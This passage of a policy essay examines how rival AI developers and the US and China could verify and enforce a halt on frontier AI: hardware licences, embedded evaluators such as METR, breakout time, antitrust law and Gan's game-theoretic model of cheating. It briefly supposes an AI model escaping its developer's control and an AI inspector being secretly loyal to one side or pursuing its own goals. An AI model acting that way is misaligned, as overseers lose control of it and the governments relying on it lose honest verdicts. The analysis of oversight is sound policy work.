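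The draft covers all three claims that B has to prove, which makes it more complete than any plan that covers only chips. It acknowledges that the plan would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information, and currently has no political support. Monitoring could also help authoritarian governments, since it requires centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. MIRI answers that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater danger to freedom, and proposes shared control over inspections and narrow legal powers. That answer will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but others will think the drawbacks are certain and the benefit is uncertain.

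### A pause button in the hardware

In their June 2025 proposal for a Compute Pause Button, Al Ramiah and colleagues take most of their methods from Scher and Thiergart but rely more on preventing violations than on catching them. They compare the difference to that between an employer withholding tax from wages and an auditor looking for unpaid tax afterwards.

Hardware licences would let a chip perform only a set amount of computation before it needed a new licence from a regulator. To begin a pause, the regulator could refuse to renew the licences for large clusters, and the chips would stop. Another feature would fix which chips can work together, so that an owner could not combine small clusters into a large one. The plan would also track important components, record who held each chip, and require sellers to identify their customers, as banks must. Export controls and production limits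 would restrict supply.

If such a system worked, A would need much less information about B. It would have to confirm that B's chips carried the right hardware and that nobody had tampered with it, but not inspect every job. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, could start with human inspectors and existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware features are not ready to use. The millions of chips already in service would need modification or separate monitoring until they wore out.

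Whoever issued the licences could stop a dangerous training run, but could also shut down a rival country's hospitals or banks if they relied on the same chips. The United States and China would be unlikely to give each other that power. They might accept a system that needed both governments' approval to stop a chip, but then either could prevent a pause.

The pause button is also weaker against forbidden research. The plan would lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved, but would not restrict the people improving them. It therefore suits a short pause better than one lasting decades.

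### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can check how staff use the company's models, which inspectors who only monitor chips would miss. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September 2026. In the essay announcing this, he calls them the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products.

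Evaluators had less access before then. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. This is a useful precedent for A and B because one evaluator examined several competitors during the same month.

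METR (2026) had narrower access still when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to test the model itself, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. An evaluator in this position can notice an inconsistency but would struggle to find something the company had left out.

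METR began an eleven-week study of Anthropic in August, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and that talks with others, including Hugging Face, are at an early stage.

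The study showed that this access can uncover uncertainty that a public report leaves out. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was probably too high, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this gap between the versions the most important point. The public statement was not false, but a rival deciding whether to halt would have wanted to know how uncertain Anthropic was, and could not have learned it from the public version.

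Even so, Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. During a halt, evaluators might therefore see a project's official records but not the work itself. They would also have trouble finding chips a company had left out of its records, so A and B would still need chip tracking.

### What evaluators can learn from bank supervisors

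Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf considers legal backing essential to those supervisors' influence, but METR lacks it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and able to work there only as long as the company permits it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

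METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In November it said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, which was awkward for a company about to list its shares. But Gyges is right that METR needs Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could end the arrangement, and would have the strongest reason to do so if evaluators were about to report that it had broken a halt.

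Legal powers would help but would not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had access and legal authority but did not use them forcefully, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. Evaluators at A and B would therefore need a rule for what happens after a bad finding, such as a deadline for notifying the other company.

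Neither company should be able to choose or dismiss its evaluators by itself. A and B could jointly appoint one team to work at both, pay it through a common fund, and treat a refusal of access as a failed inspection. They could also rotate the team's members, so that friendships and hopes of a future job have less influence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, B doesn't have to trust the first team as much.

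### Inspection that exposes secrets

The more effective an inspection is, the more it may reveal to a rival. Evidence that a developer has stopped training could expose its algorithms, its customers or the size of its next model. Governments also worry that inspectors might learn about military projects or steal a model's weights.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's study of its research, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a reasonable compromise for informing the public, though Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the redacted evidence.

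A and B might need less disclosure than that to verify a halt. METR was trying to explain why Anthropic's research had sped up, and the explanation was full of commercial secrets, while B mainly needs to know whether A has stopped. A jointly appointed team could examine A's records in private and report only "yes", "no" or "we could not tell". Without the third answer, evaluators who lacked access might feel pressure to give a company the benefit of the doubt.

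Governments that do not trust the same people could instead use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. They could use it to test A's model without showing B the weights, and to confirm that the tested model was the one A actually used. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined state. They also suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides could inspect the evidence and reveal only its verdict. Both governments would first have to be confident that the system was not secretly loyal to one of them or pursuing its own goals, and nobody can yet guarantee that.

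Until such tools are ready, greater secrecy generally means weaker verification. Counting chips and limiting their connections would avoid much of this trade-off, giving A considerable assurance about large training runs while revealing little about B's methods. Checking internal use and research requires much more access, so governments could start with the chips and add the other checks as trust or technology improved.

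American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues drew on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what verification could achieve and where it would fall short. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills to carry them out. Neither step would commit a government to a halt. Trusted data centres, secure processors and a complete record of chips all take years to build, so governments that wait for an agreement before starting would have to rely mostly on human inspectors when it took effect.

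## Would rivals keep to the agreement?

Inspectors can tell one rival that another has broken a halt, but they cannot enforce the halt. Each rival will comply only while that looks better than cheating or leaving. If the rivals are companies, competition law may forbid them from making the agreement in the first place.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme in which one company's failed test stops its rivals too. It has five steps:

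1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

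Under this scheme, when OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, Anthropic and Google would have had to hold back any similar models. Alaga and Schuett do not say what counts as similar. If A's model completes 33 of the 60 research tasks and B's completes 24, B can argue that its model is not similar enough to be held back. The invented rule avoids this argument by halting both companies when either crosses the threshold.

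Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually require pauses, but they find a shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor would test every company's models, warn the other companies when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do this, ARC Evals, now called METR. METR has now examined models from four companies, but it has no power to order a halt.

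A contract would let companies sue any member that broke it, but a court would often award damages instead of ordering that company to stop. In the invented figures used earlier, A gains $35 billion by continuing while B halts. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching A, the penalty must exceed $70 billion to deter it. That is slightly more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, but they doubt that companies would sign such a contract.

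A company might also abuse the scheme by exaggerating a failed test, either to hold back competitors when it is ahead or to catch up when it is behind. Open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder.

### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets a similar rule. If two rival developers agree to withhold better products for a year, they limit competition, even if they do it to prevent a disaster.

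Good motives may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the US Supreme Court rejected this defence. Alaga and Schuett likewise warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence for a pause.

Companies might reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. Each could commit to pause without discussing it with the others, or report a dangerous capability without mentioning its plans. A shared auditor could pass on test results so that competitors never spoke to each other. These precautions also weaken the agreement, because each company wants assurance that its rivals will halt, and the rivals avoid giving it. Using an auditor may not remove the legal risk either, since American courts have found conspiracies among competitors who dealt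 only with a common intermediary, when each knew that the others would go along.

Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle in several ways. The surest is a law requiring the halt, because A and B would then not need to agree. Congress could instead exempt agreements to pause from antitrust law. The president might also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence and protects companies that follow them from antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, but lawyers would probably dispute whether it covers a halt to AI research.

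The Justice Department could act faster by announcing that it does not intend to sue, but this would not bind European regulators or private plaintiffs. Any exemption should be narrow, because rival developers need to share evidence that they have halted but don't need to discuss prices or divide up customers.

### The Iran deal and breakout time

Governments can agree to a halt without breaking competition law, but nobody can sue them effectively if one cheats. The others need enough time to notice a violation and respond before it succeeds.

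The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was built around this problem. Negotiators used *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two or three months. The deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, and removed most of Iran's enrichment centrifuges. This raised the breakout time to about a year.

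The Iran nuclear agreement failed because Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, and by early 2023 an American defence official put its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, at about 12 days. A long breakout time can deter secret cheating, but it doesn't stop a government from leaving the agreement.

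A proposal published shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi applies the idea to AI. It would base the limit on how long it would take to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, so a model that is harmless in itself could still be too advanced to allow. A model would count as dangerous if it could improve itself fully autonomously or help someone make a biological weapon.

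The target is a breakout time of two to three years, which is deliberately long because nobody can forecast AI progress accurately. A breakout time estimated at three years might turn out to be one year. Governments could lengthen it by forbidding the most capable models or by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold. If someone published a better training method, governments would have to tighten one of these limits to restore the breakout time.

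The proposal puts full self-improvement one to two years away at the present pace, and the best freely downloadable models six to eight months behind the frontier. If governments destroyed every model more capable than the downloadable ones, a cheater working at the present pace would need about 18 to 32 months to reach full self-improvement. To delay a cheater for long enough, the agreement would probably also have to restrict chips.

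Uranium enrichment is more like AI development than the proposal suggests. The proposal contrasts the two on the grounds that AI speeds up its own development, while each step of enrichment takes the same work. But enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for a bomb, so the remaining enrichment goes quickly. A limit on AI at 80 percent of a dangerous capability could likewise leave much less than a fifth of the development time remaining.

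### Gan's model of a two-country halt

The economist Li Gan studies how this margin changes during a halt. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research and keep acquiring chips.

The follower normally advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's discoveries. If only the leader halts, the follower soon has less to copy, so it slows down as it catches up.

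In a simplified version of the model, the follower starts 100 points behind. Its own research closes 3.4 points a month, and copying closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would at its initial pace of 16.7 points a month, because copying yields less as the gap shrinks. After six months, 31 points remain. The catch-up time in months is ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d*, where *G* is the starting gap, *a* is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and *d* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month.

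During a joint halt, the gap between leader and follower stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the halt needs 12 months to catch up, while one that starts in month 24 needs only 5.74 months. By then the leader has less than half as long to respond, although its lead appears unchanged.

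Gan then asks whether the two countries would want to comply. In the main example, each country gets a value of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other waits, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the leader discovers cheating before the follower catches up, the leader restarts its research and the cheater gets 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent. It is worth 1.0 to a country if discovered in time and 3.2 if not, so its expected value at that chance is about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as complying. When there is less time to respond to a violation, inspectors must work more intensively to achieve the same chance of timely discovery. Each country will accept an inspection burden of at most 1.5, the difference in value between complying and racing.

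| Months since the halt began | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Is the halt still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

In month 18.9, the response window is 6.89 months and the cost of inspections reaches 1.5. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost them more than the agreement was worth.

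Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also do the same safety research and inspectors verify it. The verified research makes complying safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month halt remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts. Doubling the cost prevents cooperation from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

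Rivals that are closer together have less time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and cooperation is impossible at the original monitoring cost. Companies A and B are even closer, since they finished similar models in the same month. However, evaluators inside both companies could probably monitor them much more cheaply than countries can be monitored.

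The response window shrinks because compute grows. An agreement that also froze both countries' stocks of chips would prevent this, at least in this model.

### How much to trust month 18.9

Gan chose most of the numbers that produce this date. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's judgements, but Gan assumed the rate of compute growth, the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring. Gan also assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks and the leader needs a 12-month advance to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation ends in month 12.4.

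The assumed danger of a race matters even more. In the main example, a race between the two countries has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts the chance at 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather wait and lose than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so the follower could cheat without expecting a response. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart it believable, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

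The minimum level of monitoring can deter a country from cheating, but a secret advance would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent from the beginning would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times the agreement's value to it. A government that is overconfident, or desperate for a temporary advantage, may therefore cheat even though the model predicts that it won't.

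Even when cooperation is possible, a race remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. If the United States expects China to race, its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. China faces the same choice. For the treaty to work, each government has to believe that the other will comply, and good inspections alone may not be enough to convince them.

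The precise dates are therefore of little use to negotiators. But a monitoring system that works on the first day may be inadequate two years later, so the agreement should require inspections to become faster as computing power grows.

### Could the United States slow down first?

Without an agreement, the United States could still slow its own companies. Many people object that China would then overtake them. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this fear was exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. That reason no longer holds, since Alibaba's best model was close behind Anthropic's on a public leaderboard in March 2026.

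AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up because its developers rely heavily on American discoveries. The United States could use that time to work on safety and speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. China might also decide to regulate. American companies have weak protection against foreign spies, so in a race, China could steal a very powerful model soon after its developer finished it.

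In Gan's simulation, the leader can move very slowly and still stay ahead until it finishes, provided it spends at least 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research. If it spends only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But a leader that is barely ahead has no time to respond, and some ways of slowing down increase the danger.

| The leader's policy while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if both countries continue until they finish |
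|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| A monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| A 12-month halt with safety research | 29% | 94% |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68 percent. Both measures slow the leader most when its models are already very powerful. The follower then catches up, so two countries have dangerous models, and the follower has done less safety research. A limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly and gives the follower less opportunity to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

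This is a serious problem for two of AI Futures Project's designs, especially the risk ceiling. The project wants most of the delay to come late, which may be the worst time to slow down if China keeps racing. But Gan's results support the project's proposal to reserve compute for customers and safety, and they don't show that the United States must wait for a treaty.

The last column gives reason not to expect much from acting alone. If the danger from the follower continues after the leader finishes, no policy in the table lowers the total risk below 86 percent. Even a 24-month joint halt leaves it at 79 percent in that case, because the follower resumes with weaker safety practices. An agreement would therefore also have to cover what both countries do after the halt.

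### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI, which China says will cover risks and benefits and the White House calls a dialogue on "Super Intelligence".

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would share methods for testing models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of which incidents the governments must report, who would answer messages on the channel, or what should happen after a warning.

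If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and Chinese officials notified Washington, American officials could tell US companies to look for the same fault. That would be valuable, but neither government has an agreed duty to halt anything. The notification channel could carry the news that triggers a stop only if the governments had already agreed on which incidents require one and how to respond.

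Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how AI is used but would not slow the training of more capable models. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

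Xi has been more willing than Trump to speak publicly about controlling AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to address security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But China's foreign ministry said in September that the country had no plans to slow down. In his statements, Xi showed interest in safety cooperation but did not offer to halt AI development.

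In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A common list of tests would be easier to negotiate than a halt and could later provide the measurements a halt would need. The list would not cover models that companies use only for their own research unless the governments extended it.

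Amodei makes a pause conditional on a freeze in China that others can verify. This avoids giving China time to catch up, but it also lets the Chinese government veto any American pause. Gan's model suggests that the condition is reasonable for a long halt but stricter than necessary for a short one, because the follower needs some time to catch up.

A company can pause for much less time than a country can before losing its lead. David Sacks overlooks this when he dares American companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The leading company's closest rival could overtake it within weeks, and the two cannot safely agree to stop unless the government addresses antitrust law.

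### Making a violation costly

A government can fine a company that breaks a halt, and it can prosecute the company's managers. To deter a company, the fines have to be at least as large as its gain from continuing. At the FRONTIER Act's proposed maximum of $10 million a day, company A could continue for 3,500 days before the fines equalled the $35 billion it gains in the invented example. The threat of prison for wilful violations would probably worry its managers more.

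No court can enforce the agreement against the United States or China, so each would have to enforce it by responding to the other's violations. The response in Gan's model is to restart research, which removes the cheater's advantage but also ends the halt. This is too severe for a minor breach. If inspectors find that China has failed to declare 2 percent of its chips, the United States may overlook this rather than begin a race, and China could then hide a few more.

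A treaty therefore needs smaller penalties too. It could require a country that hides 20,000 chips to shut down 40,000 others and admit more inspectors, while the rest of the halt stays in force. The parties should agree on these penalties beforehand, because during a dispute each will prefer penalties that hurt the other side.

The AI Futures Project's idea of mutually assured compute destruction addresses the largest violations, because neither country could use its stockpile of chips to win a race that followed the agreement's collapse. This threat may be more credible than a threat to start a race that could kill everyone. But a false alarm could destroy computers that hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses depend on. Inspectors would need very strong evidence before anyone carried out the threat, and collecting it would use up some of the time available to respond.

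### Which countries have to join?

Nearly 200 countries could refuse to sign, but few of them could train a frontier model. MIRI's draft treaty relies on denying advanced chips to countries outside its coalition. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and nearly every country eventually joined.

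Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how long such a coalition could safely ignore an outsider. Suppose a country is 12 months behind, has 1 percent of the leader's compute, and cannot copy from the leader. If its compute doubles every six months, it needs about 31 months to catch up with a halted coalition. If it cannot get more chips, it needs about seven years. With 10 percent of the leader's compute, it needs about 16 months in the first case and 27 months in the second.

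These estimates are optimistic, since an outsider could start with a downloadable or stolen model and hire researchers from the countries that had stopped. Still, they show why the coalition could probably last several years without most governments joining, if it controlled the supply of chips. It would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and other important suppliers to cooperate, even if they had no frontier developers.

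China already has large data centres, capable developers and a growing chip industry, so an embargo would not hold it back for long enough. A coalition without China could halt development for several months, perhaps a year if its estimate of the American lead was right. A longer halt would need China's consent, and China would have the same reason to insist on American participation.
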